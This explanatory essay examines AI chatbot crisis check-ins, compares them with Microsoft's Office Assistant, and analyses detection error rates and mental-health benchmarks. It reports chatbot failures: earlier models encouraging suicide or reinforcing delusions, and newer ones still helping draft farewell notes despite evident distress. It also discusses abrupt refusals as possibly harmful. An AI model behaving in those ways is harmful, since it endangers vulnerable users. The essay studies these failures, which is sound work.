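# AI check-ins with users in crisis: lessons from intrusive software assistants

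## What an AI check-in is and when it happens

An AI check-in is an unprompted message or action that a chatbot starts because it has detected possible risk to the user. It may be a question about whether someone is safe, a card with a helpline number, or a notice to a relative. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all make some kind of check-in, and the practice is recent. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. By August 2025, OpenAI had a set of safeguards, which it described in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) after several cases of people turning to ChatGPT during acute crises.

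A person is in crisis when distress overwhelms their ability to cope. They sometimes also have suicidal thoughts, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (extreme energy and confidence, often with very little sleep). People in crisis do not always recognise it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The company acknowledged at the time that ChatGPT might take this for play and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions about it.

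Clinicians treat suicide risk as a matter of degree. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a spectrum that runs from self-harm without any wish to die, through passive thoughts of death, to planning, intent and an attempt. People move along it in both directions, sometimes within one conversation. No one can predict with certainty who will act. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, as saying that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the following couple of years. A check-in is therefore a response to signs of danger, and most people who show those signs will survive with or without it.

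### What sets off a check-in

A check-in can come from either the chatbot's own language model, which the developer trains to detect distress and respond with care, or a classifier. Anthropic describes its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further resources could help. The classifier triggers the helpline banner in Claude, so the banner can appear next to a reply from Claude that doesn't express concern.

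A plain statement of suicidal intent is the easiest trigger to build. Anthropic's classifier also flags fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm, and Anthropic extends detection to users who want advice on helping someone else in distress. Many users in these two groups will not be in crisis themselves.

Risk that builds up slowly is harder to catch. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article by psychiatrists and other researchers, argues that a minority of users drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, often with no single message that marks the change. OpenAI has found that its safeguards also weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive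 conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's remedy, which is to carry context forward within a chat and from one chat to the next. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps these "safety summaries" for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises, so that it can interpret a request that looks innocent by itself in light of what came before.

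### The range of responses

Once the system detects possible risk, it can respond in at least seven ways. Roughly from mildest to strongest, they are a caring question, a helpline card, a suggestion to take a break, a switch to a different model, a refusal, an alert to another person, and a call to emergency services. Products combine these responses.

An AI can check in by asking a caring question that keeps the conversation going. OpenAI has published a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and it ends with a question about which part feels most frightening. A human precedent is QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), which trains members of the public to ask someone directly about suicidal thoughts, persuade them to accept help and direct them to it. One of the people Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots could fill this role.

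A helpline card refers the user to outside help. Companies differ on how long it should stay visible. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that users can dismiss the banner, which then stays hidden for about two hours. In Google's Gemini, signs of a suicidal crisis bring up a "one-touch" panel for calling, texting or chatting with a helpline, and the option remains visible for the rest of the conversation, according to *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026).

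The break suggestion is a borderline case of a check-in because session length triggers it, not anything the user has written. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up that opens with "Just checking in", followed by a question about whether this is a good time for a break and a button to keep chatting. OpenAI announced in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that teenagers now get these reminders more often.

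In September 2025, OpenAI began switching some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI said it did this because these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently.

OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide or self-harm instructions and to show local crisis resources when it refuses. A refusal becomes a check-in when it includes an offer of help the user did not ask for. Morrin doubts that stopping abruptly is harmless, because imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with poorer outcomes and a dropped connection to a crisis line can cut short a caller's recovery. This evidence comes from conversations between humans, and Morrin acknowledges that it does not prove any particular chatbot rule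 harmful.

The two strongest responses are forms of escalation, which means passing the concern to someone else. OpenAI alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, and since May 2026 it has let adults name a Trusted Contact whom it may notify (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT directs people to seek emergency help in the most serious cases, which leaves the user to make the call. In August 2025 the company wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, although it might refer an imminent threat to other people. Some human helplines, by contrast, will call the police themselves when they judge the danger imminent, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people avoid helplines because they fear this will lead to an involuntary psychiatric hold.

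Paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for their own good, becomes a serious worry toward the stronger end of this range. A banner that the user can close hardly interferes at all. A refusal or a message to a parent does interfere, even when most people would think it justified. Consent also matters, because an adult who has named a Trusted Contact has agreed to the alert in advance, while a stranger's call to the police may go against the person's wishes.

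### How many users are affected

The best available numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, about one in 670, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07%, about one in 1,400, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

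Platformer put ChatGPT's audience at that time at more than 800 million people a week. The arithmetic is short:

- 0.15% of 800 million = 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people a week
- 0.07% of 800 million = 0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

These figures count people whose messages contain signs of crisis, whether or not they are in crisis. The 0.15% excludes people who conceal suicidal thoughts and may include people whose words merely resemble suicidal intent. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly total either, since the same person can appear in more than one week. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved, because a small change in how such rare events are measured can greatly change the result. It does not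 appear to have updated the percentages since. In its May 2026 posts, it called such cases rare but gave no number.

The signs are even rarer when counted by message. OpenAI found explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000. A detector has to find these messages without flagging too many of the others.

### False alarms and misses

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, is a check-in with someone who is not in crisis. A miss, or false negative, is a crisis the system fails to detect.

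Reducing one tends to increase the other. Suppose a classifier scores each conversation from 0 to 100 for signs of danger. A user who writes openly about wanting to die scores 95. A novelist drafting a funeral scene scores 60. A third user, who is in crisis but doesn't mention it, asks only for help wording a goodbye to friends and scores 45. A fourth complains that a deadline is killing them and scores 20. With a threshold of 80, the system responds to the first user but misses the one writing the goodbye. With a threshold of 40, it reaches both but also shows the novelist a helpline card. No threshold sorts all four correctly, because the novelist scores higher than a user who is in danger.

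OpenAI also tolerates some false positives in order to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations. Anthropic goes further and tells Claude's users that it would rather offer support needlessly than fail to reach someone who could use it. That policy is reasonable for a banner that takes a second to dismiss, but it would be a poor one for calls to the police. Flags also create work whenever people have to read them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

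The trade-off holds for a given detector, but a better detector can reduce both errors at once, usually because it has more information. In the example, knowing that the third user had written about hopelessness the day before would raise that user's score above the novelist's. OpenAI's safety summaries are an attempt to provide this kind of context. In the company's own tests, which simulated high-risk situations, the summaries improved safe responses across multiple conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The company also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries. The second result is encouraging, but it measures how much people liked the replies, not how many false alarms there were.

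AI models can still miss signs of a crisis, especially when those signs are indirect. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The newer models were far less likely than their predecessors to openly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most would still help with a task, such as writing a farewell note, when the distress behind it should have been apparent. Some recommended support and supplied the text in the same reply. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) covers research by the company Mpathic, which also found that the leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

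A system can also detect distress and still give the user nothing. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME, describes new research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but prone to leaving out the referral. This is not a miss by the definition above, though the user could hardly tell the difference. The same is true of alerts that never arrive, a failure that *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported in October.

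### Why older software assistants are relevant

Developers have long experience with proactive assistance, which is help that software offers before the user requests it. The best-known example is Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip that most people remember as Clippy. It inferred what people might need from what they did in a document, then offered help. A crisis check-in has the same structure, because the software infers a hidden need from behaviour alone and offers help uninvited. The inference may well be harder for a check-in. Morrin points out that two people can write almost the same words in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least. The article also warns that users may disengage if safety measures interrupt them too much and seem intrusive, which was also a complaint about the paperclip.

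The comparison has limits, most obviously because the stakes differ. An unwanted offer to format a letter wastes a few seconds, and a user who gets no offer can still write the letter. A missed crisis can end in a death, so it may be worth accepting a rate of false alarms in AI check-ins that would be far too high for a word processor.

The setting also differs. The Office Assistant interrupted people who were working by themselves, whereas a chatbot's user is already in a conversation, where being asked a question is normal. A caring question benefits from this more than a pop-up does. OpenAI's break reminder, for example, is a box that users have to click or tap through, and Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns* likened it to the reminders in some Nintendo products.

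Finally, the user may have come for help. People didn't open a word processor to get emotional support from its paperclip assistant, but some do bring their worst thoughts to a chatbot, and sometimes to nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who, before she died, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. For someone in that position, silence would be strange, and a check-in that closes the subject could be worse than an intrusive one. Morrin compares an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist leaving the room when the conversation becomes difficult.

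## Why users rejected the Microsoft Office Assistant

Microsoft introduced the Office Assistant in Office 97. By 2001 the company had switched it off by default and was mocking it in publicity for the next version of Office. The Assistant grew out of Lumière, a more careful Microsoft Research project that began in 1993. Its researchers wanted software to infer from people's behaviour what they needed, and to estimate whether they would welcome help before offering any.

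### How Lumière decided when to offer help

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet program. Excel did not normally report what its users were doing, so the researchers worked with its developers on a special version that did. It recorded the menus and dialog boxes a person opened, the cells or charts they selected, and some of their mouse and keyboard actions. Another layer of software turned these records into descriptions of behaviour, such as searching through several menus or pausing after a scroll.

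Some of this behaviour suggests that a person is stuck. Someone who opens one menu after another may be looking for a command. Someone who undoes an action, or opens a dialog box and closes it without using it, probably got a result they did not want. A sudden pause after steady work can mean that the person is puzzling over something or that something unrelated has distracted them. The researchers included the possibility of distraction in their model.

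Lumière combined these clues in a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. The size of each revision depends on how much more common the evidence is when people want help than when they don't. In an invented example, users want help 10% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 9. If a pause is three times as common among users who want help, seeing one raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If a recent search through the menus is six times as common among them, seeing that as well raises the odds to 18 to 9, or 67%. Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the two clues are otherwise unrelated. Either clue alone would leave the probability below 50%. Lumière also gave an action less weight as other actions followed it.

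The model estimated how likely an Excel user was to have each of about 40 problems, and how likely the user was to want help at that moment. It makes sense to estimate these separately, because a person can be building a chart and not want help with it.

Lumière offered help only when the probability that the user wanted it passed a threshold the user had set. *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's web page about the research, describes a slider that came with every offer and ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". In one demonstration, a user looked through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused, and a small window of suggestions appeared without taking over the keyboard. If the user ignored the window, it displayed "Sorry for the Bother" in its title bar and closed. Lumière would not repeat the offer until its estimate of the most likely topics changed. The researchers also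 experimented with weighing the benefit of an offer against the disruption it would cause, and with saving recommendations for the end of a session.

### What happened when human experts gave the advice

The researchers had also tested how well people could do the same job, using Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person operates what participants believe is a working system. They gave people with varying experience of Excel a set of spreadsheet tasks and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and occasionally guess how to help. Experts who did not know what the tasks were watched each participant's screen from a separate room and typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor.

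They could work out what people were trying to do, but found it hard. They were typically unsure both of the person's goal and of what help would be worth giving. Sometimes they suddenly recognized the goal after a period of confusion.

Participants knew that the system was experimental, yet they usually read its advice carefully and often took it seriously. When an expert guessed wrong, participants would often start trying the features that the expert had described. The expert took this as proof that the guess had been right and gave more advice in the same direction, so the participant drifted further from the task.

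With practice the experts became more cautious about offering advice. They broke it into small steps and made it conditional, beginning with "if you are trying to do..." Horvitz and colleagues give no figures for any of this, so it is unclear how often the false confirmation occurred. A check-in system could still repeat the experts' error if it treats engagement as evidence of risk, because a user may answer a mistaken question about suicide at length.

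### What reached customers

The Office Assistant also descended from Microsoft Bob, which Microsoft launched in January 1995. Bob covered the usual Windows screen with a cartoon home, where users clicked on household objects, such as a pad of paper to write a letter, and an animated dog guided them. Adults found Bob belittling, according to *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a post for SIGCIS, a society of computing historians.

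Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, describes the idea behind the Assistant in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*. Office users who got stuck would go down the hall to find the colleague who knew the software best, and the Office team wanted to build this "guru" into the product. The Assistant answered typed questions and monitored what people did so that it could suggest help. Its character, by default a paperclip, also delivered routine messages, such as the question about saving a file, so people encountered it during ordinary work.

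Microsoft left much of Lumière out of the Office Assistant. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Assistant kept no lasting profile of its users and did not account for their skill. It used a few simple, recent actions instead of patterns over time. When someone typed a question, it ignored what they had just been doing. It also lacked the part of Lumière that offered help unprompted when the user probably wanted it, so people saw the Bayesian model's suggestions only if they asked.

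Horvitz explains that the unrequested offers came from a separate, fairly simple set of rules that the Office team added to bring the character forward with tips. Most notoriously, if someone started a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, the paperclip appeared and offered to help with the letter. Sinofsky calls this "the mistake". It had seemed acceptable because Word already advertised its letter feature in a yellow bar across the top of the screen. Anyone who clicked "Yes" got an extremely complicated series of options, most of which went unused.

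A person who types "Dear Susan" at the top of a blank page is very probably writing a letter, so the Assistant's guess about the user's goal was excellent. But the greeting didn't show whether the person wanted help, which Lumière estimated separately but Office 97 didn't estimate at all. An AI check-in can fail in the same way, by correctly detecting that a user is in despair and then offering something the user has no use for.

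### The dispute over the missing research

According to Horvitz, Office 97 included the researchers' method for working out what people needed but not their restraint about interrupting. He writes that the research team worried about the rule-based tips as soon as they heard of the plan, because they expected the tips to distract people. They hoped later versions would use the Bayesian method to decide when to offer help, and would offer it in windows that nobody had to dismiss. The 1998 paper supports the factual part of this account by listing what Office 97 had left out, and the researchers had little reason to exaggerate because they were still working closely with the Office division. Horvitz had played down the Assistant's intelligence earlier, in an interview with Salon (1997), which reported that it guessed at people's questions from probabilities attached to keywords.

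Sinofsky was hurt when, a few years later, one of the researchers told a journalist that the Office team had simply used too little of the research. The Assistant had been as much the researchers' work as the Office team's. He argues that Office had so many commands, and gave people so many choices at any moment, that the AI of the time could not judge what would be helpful. Even a human expert looking over someone's shoulder finds it hard to help without being annoying.

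Both are partly right. The limits of 1990s AI didn't force Microsoft to ship the letter offer, and a "bother me less" slider would have given annoyed users a way to reduce the interruptions. But nobody showed that the full Lumière method would have worked across Office. The prototype covered about 40 problems in one program, while the Assistant had to handle up to thousands of goals in each program. The human experts struggled even when they were watching one person.

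Lumière also held back a repeated offer only until the likely topics changed. Its lasting profile recorded the tasks people had completed and the help topics they had read, but Horvitz and colleagues do not mention storing refusals. Someone who turned down help with a letter on Monday might well have got the same offer on Tuesday.

### The social explanation

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, two Stanford researchers who advised the Office team, had found that people respond to computers much as they respond to other people. Their *Social and Natural Interfaces* (1997) even claims that everyone expects computers to obey many social rules. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) traces the paperclip largely to this theory. The theory also implies a risk, because people who treat a character as a person will judge its manners.

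In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, Nass considers the paperclip's manners abysmal. It kept offering to help write a letter however often the user had declined, and it gave the same unhelpful answer when a user rephrased a question. It never learned users' names or preferences. Few people would like a human colleague who behaved this way.

In 1998 Microsoft asked Nass for evidence that the paperclip could be improved. Nass thought that fixing its habits would take advanced AI, so he looked for a simpler way to make it popular. In the new version, the paperclip asked whether its help had been useful. If the user clicked "no", it said it was angry at Microsoft's help system, opened a complaint email and urged the user to be tougher. Nass showed this to 25 people and reports that nearly all of them praised it.

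The demonstration suggests that a character can become likeable without its help getting better. It does not show that people would have kept the paperclip switched on, because they were reacting to a new joke and Nass mentions no comparison group. Nass overstates the technical obstacle, since software only has to store a refusal to avoid repeating the offer.

*Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Luke Swartz's student thesis at Stanford, found that people's reactions to a helper depended on how they labelled it, whether it appeared as a character, and whether it followed social etiquette. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different helpers to learn whether the fault lay in the whole idea or only in Microsoft's execution. Swartz concluded that both were at fault. The paperclip's main fault was its offer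 to help write a letter, and a good helper would have left people feeling in control. Some users did find the paperclip helpful, or at least entertaining.

*About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009) quotes two more of Swartz's findings. Beginners, whom Microsoft most wanted to help, were unsure what the Assistant was for. More experienced users blamed it for things that other parts of Word did, such as automatic formatting. Other features may therefore have caused some of the hatred. Claude's users could similarly blame Claude for the helpline banner, which it does not trigger.

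### Switched off by default

On 11 April 2001, Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP would have the Assistant turned off by default. The official reason was that Office had become so easy to use that nobody needed the paperclip. A few days later, Microsoft product manager Lisa Gurry was a little more candid on the radio, in WNYC Studios' *Mr. Clippy* (2001). She said that the evidence of dislike was mostly anecdotal, and mentioned customers' comments and a television sketch in which someone shot the paperclip. She also said that the Assistant was quite popular when it first came out.

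Users seem to have been more divided over the Assistant than the jokes suggest. In *Clippy and User Experience*, Kennedy (2004) reports that Chris Pratley, another Microsoft manager, believed about half of users liked it. Pratley didn't think this was good enough when a large share of the others strongly disliked it. An average satisfaction score would have hidden that split, and could hide a similar one among people who receive check-ins.

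Users could turn the Assistant off in any version, but Pratley acknowledged that software faults sometimes brought it back, and that Microsoft didn't fix them until Office XP. An off switch that fails this way is arguably worse than none, because the Assistant returns after the user has already refused it. A columnist for MSDN (2011), Microsoft's magazine for developers, understated the problem by describing it as a dispute about the default state of one checkbox. Microsoft removed the Assistant entirely in Office 2007.

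### Separating the possible causes

Bad guesses, repeated offers, an irritating character and help of little value could each explain why users rejected the Office Assistant. It had all four problems, so complaints about it cannot show which mattered most. Two experiments at Georgia Tech provide a little evidence. In both, students used an unfamiliar text editor while a talking face on the screen gave advice that a hidden experimenter controlled.

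In *Be Quiet?*, a study with 49 participants, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko compared a helper that volunteered suggestions with one that only answered questions, and with a printed manual. All the participants who used a helper in the study already knew the paperclip, and most called it annoying or worse. Only four of the 18 people whose helper just answered questions liked the idea of unrequested suggestions, yet 12 of the 15 who received such suggestions reacted favourably. So offering help uninvited cannot have been the whole problem. But these suggestions were unusually good. They came from a person who knew the editor, they concerned only commands that the participant had not yet used or asked about, and the helper suggested each command at most once.

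Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004) varied the quality of an assistant's help in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*. Participants rated its suggestions 4.2 out of 7 for usefulness when half were irrelevant and 4.6 when all were relevant, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong answers to participants' own questions lowered ratings much more, from 6.4 for an assistant that answered correctly to 4.6 for one that got half of its answers wrong. People apparently do not expect every uninvited suggestion to be relevant, but with only 51 participants in five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

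Users may also forgive a bad guess more easily if they can ignore it. Four participants complained that the paperclip's text box demanded attention, whereas they could ignore the talking face's advice and keep working. SIGCIS draws a similar contrast with the red line under misspelled words, which people can deal with whenever they like. This is mildly encouraging about false alarms in check-ins, although a user may take a mistaken question about suicide more personally than an irrelevant tip about a keyboard shortcut.

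The Assistant's failure to remember refusals probably did more harm than its bad guesses. SIGCIS cites Pratley as saying that Microsoft had optimised the Assistant for first-time use, and adds that even new users found it obnoxious once the same suggestion kept coming back. This would explain why it did well early on. Sinofsky remembers frequent praise in tests before the release, as well as hostility from technical users. Short tests cannot show how people will feel about an offer the twentieth time they see it, and the Georgia Tech experiments had the same limitation because each participant came for a single session. The case against repetition therefore rests on recollection and plausibility. Settling it would have required a study of people using the same Assistant for months, with a memory for refusals added.

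The character bothered some people much more than others. In each Georgia Tech experiment, four participants said they liked the Assistant better with a different appearance, such as a cat or a dog. One of them kept the cat for amusement rather than help. In the later experiment, about half of the participants liked the researchers' own talking face, and the rest were put off by it.

Replacing one animal character with another may not be enough, however. Mental Floss' *Study Investigates Why We Hate Digital Assistants Like Clippy* describes research in which people enjoyed a computer game less when their helper had humanlike features. The researchers argued that this was because such a helper can make players feel less independent, while a faceless one seems like a mere tool.

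Finally, the Assistant recognised few situations and had limited advice for each, and accepting its help with a letter made more work for the user. Better advice might not have made it much more useful. In the comparison with the printed manual, people with either kind of helper took about 870 seconds on average to finish their editing and people with the manual took 805, a difference that could easily be chance. If an expert's advice saves no time on a simple task, the Assistant's advice will seldom justify the interruption. Someone in crisis may have far more to gain from an offer of help, but only if accepting it leads to more useful help than the letter wizard gave.

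## Detecting a crisis in conversation and counting the false alarms

The Office Assistant could identify a letter by "Dear" and a name alone. Few phrases are such a reliable sign of a crisis, and people in crisis are much rarer than people writing letters. Because they are so rare, most of the people a detector flags may not be in crisis, even if it classifies almost everyone correctly.

### How software detects risk

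Some people say outright that they want to die, while others give less direct signs. Saltz and Leibowicz mention a theory that people can come to want suicide when they feel both that they are a burden and that they don't belong. The most reliable indicators of future risk are past suicide attempts and self-harm, but most AI systems have no access to this history, so a chatbot has to work mainly from what the user types.

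The chatbot's own language model can take the whole conversation into account, including its tone. OpenAI trains its models using "taxonomies", detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how ChatGPT should and shouldn't respond. Clinicians also write ideal responses to sample prompts. But the model usually produces no separate record of its judgement, so a reply that shows no concern could mean either that it missed the danger or that it noticed the danger and answered badly.

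A classifier is easier to check because it produces a score. Developers can compare the scores with human judgements and move the threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. The company was adjusting its thresholds in response. But no threshold will help a classifier that looks at one message at a time if the danger only becomes clear over several messages.

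OpenAI's safety summaries address this problem with short notes that carry earlier warning signs forward. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note can affect later conversations. If a note attributes a fictional character's despair to the novelist, the novelist's next innocent request may look alarming.

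Monitoring people for longer also creates more opportunities for error. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week has a roughly 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm in that time. The errors probably aren't independent, since a horror writer will set off the classifier more often than most people. Still, a detector can look much more accurate when its error rate is measured per message rather than per user.

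### Why most flags can be wrong

Three measures describe how well a detector works:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people in crisis whom the detector flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of people not in crisis whom it leaves alone. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who really are in crisis.

The third also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all users who are in crisis in a given period:

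positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are in crisis. That percentage matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The chatbot's detector catches 90% of the people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

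| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are correct, or about 12%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,000 people instead of 9,985, and about 57% of its flags would be correct. Catching every person in crisis while the false-alarm rate stayed at 1% would raise the share of correct flags only from 12% to 13%. When a condition is this rare, a developer who wants more of the flags to be correct should reduce false alarms first.

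The odds calculation in the Lumière example gives the same answer. The odds of crisis start at 1,500 to 998,500, or about 1 to 666. A flag is 90 times as common among people in crisis, so it raises the odds to 90 to 666, a probability of 12%. In the Lumière example, 10% of Excel users wanted help, so 91% of the users flagged by the same detector would have wanted it. The designers of office software still annoyed people, even though their problem was far easier in this respect.

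Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. The detector in the table is right about 99% of users, but one that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% and would miss every user in crisis.

With a 1% weekly false-alarm rate, a service with 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's audience in late 2025, would produce about 8 million false alarms a week. If these fell on users at random, about 41% of users would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year.

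### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI describes the same trade-off in a footnote to its October 2025 post, using the terms "precision" (positive predictive value) and "recall" (sensitivity). It compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI gives no figure for either measure in that post or in its May 2026 post about safety summaries.

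The figures OpenAI does give concern how ChatGPT responds once a conversation is dangerous. In automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so ChatGPT's failure rate in everyday use should be much lower than 9%. The test comes closer to measuring sensitivity than specificity, but it measures neither exactly, because a model can recognise a crisis and still reply poorly.

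In May 2026, OpenAI reported that its latest changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. It didn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

Anthropic says that it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems. This is reassuring, but it doesn't let outsiders estimate how many check-ins go to the wrong people. They would need to know how many users are flagged each week and what share of those flags, in a random sample, clinicians judged correct. A company could publish both figures without revealing anyone's conversation.

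### What the independent tests measure

Mpathic's findings about subtle risk come from mPACT, a benchmark the company released in May 2026. Its suicide test consists of 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 licensed clinicians, according to Axios. Mpathic tested six models. Its *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini—Avoid Harm* (2026) explains that trained clinicians rated the replies on how well the model detected the risk, interpreted it and responded. Higher-risk scenarios count more toward the score.

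Almost all the models struggled with subtle signs. GeekWire reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when the risk was obvious but less well with early warning signs. GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding harm but was not always proactive enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score.

All the models did worst on eating disorders. People with eating disorders tend to describe their eating as dieting, discipline or healthy living, and so do millions of healthy people. A clue nearly as common among healthy people as among ill ones barely changes the odds that someone is ill. A detector sensitive enough to catch these cases from a single remark would flag an enormous number of ordinary dieters, so it would need to look for patterns over time instead.

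Mpathic sells its services to leading AI companies and discloses that it may have tested its clients' models, though it says it applies the same standards to everyone. Its commercial interest could bias its results in either direction, since it has reason to please its clients and also to find problems they would pay to fix. Its announcement ranks the models but does not give the share of risky conversations each one detected, so the finding about subtle signs is hard to quantify.

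VERA-MH, another benchmark for suicide risk, is open source. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a language model plays 100 fictional users, or personas, with different backgrounds and levels of risk. The recommended test uses two conversations per persona, with up to 30 turns each. A second language model then answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about the behaviour of the chatbot being tested. It rates whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, directed the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of AI.

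In an earlier trial with human raters, chatbots did much better on the first of these than on the second. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. In only four of the 270 ratings for detection (1.5%), the clinicians judged that the chatbot had failed to flag a risk. But in 144 of the 270 ratings for the next step (53.3%), they judged that it had failed to find out whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe.

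The 1.5% looks hard to reconcile with mPACT's finding that models struggle with subtle signs. One likely reason is that the simulated users were fairly open. Clinicians rated the users' disclosure as moderate or high in 73% of the cases where they saw any risk. They also found the users' communication only somewhat realistic. Distress would presumably be much harder to detect in people who hide it.

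VERA-MH was not designed to measure false alarms, and Belli and colleagues warn against using the detection rating alone to measure accuracy. Ninety of its 100 personas have some level of suicide risk. In 1,000 conversations with that mix, the detector in the table would catch 810 of the 900 risky ones and wrongly flag one of the other 100. More than 99% of its flags would be correct, compared with 12% among real users. The recommended test includes only 20 conversations with personas who aren't at risk. A chatbot could raise no false alarms in those 20 and still have an actual false-alarm rate above 10%. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 0.1% would take thousands of ordinary conversations.

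The scoring also rates a miss as having high potential for harm but a false alarm as only "suboptimal". This is defensible for one conversation, but it gives a developer who trains a chatbot to do well on the test little reason to worry about millions of small annoyances. VERA-MH scores only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups, so Claude's helpline banner would earn no credit. It also scores each conversation separately, so it cannot test a system that remembers earlier ones.

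Spring Health, the mental health company where most of the VERA-MH researchers work, has a commercial interest too. It has tested its own AI on the benchmark and advertises a score of 82 out of 100, ahead of general-purpose chatbots.

### Tests of long conversations

Even 30 turns is short compared with some conversations that have ended badly. Morrin points out that many newer tests use five turns, whereas harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. The article cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations, which found that language models performed worse over several turns than in a single turn.

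In OpenAI's own test, which ran to 40 turns, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as conversations got longer, while the October version stayed fairly steady. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. Because the simulated users asked for self-harm instructions, the test is better evidence that ChatGPT keeps refusing such requests than that it notices distress that users haven't mentioned.

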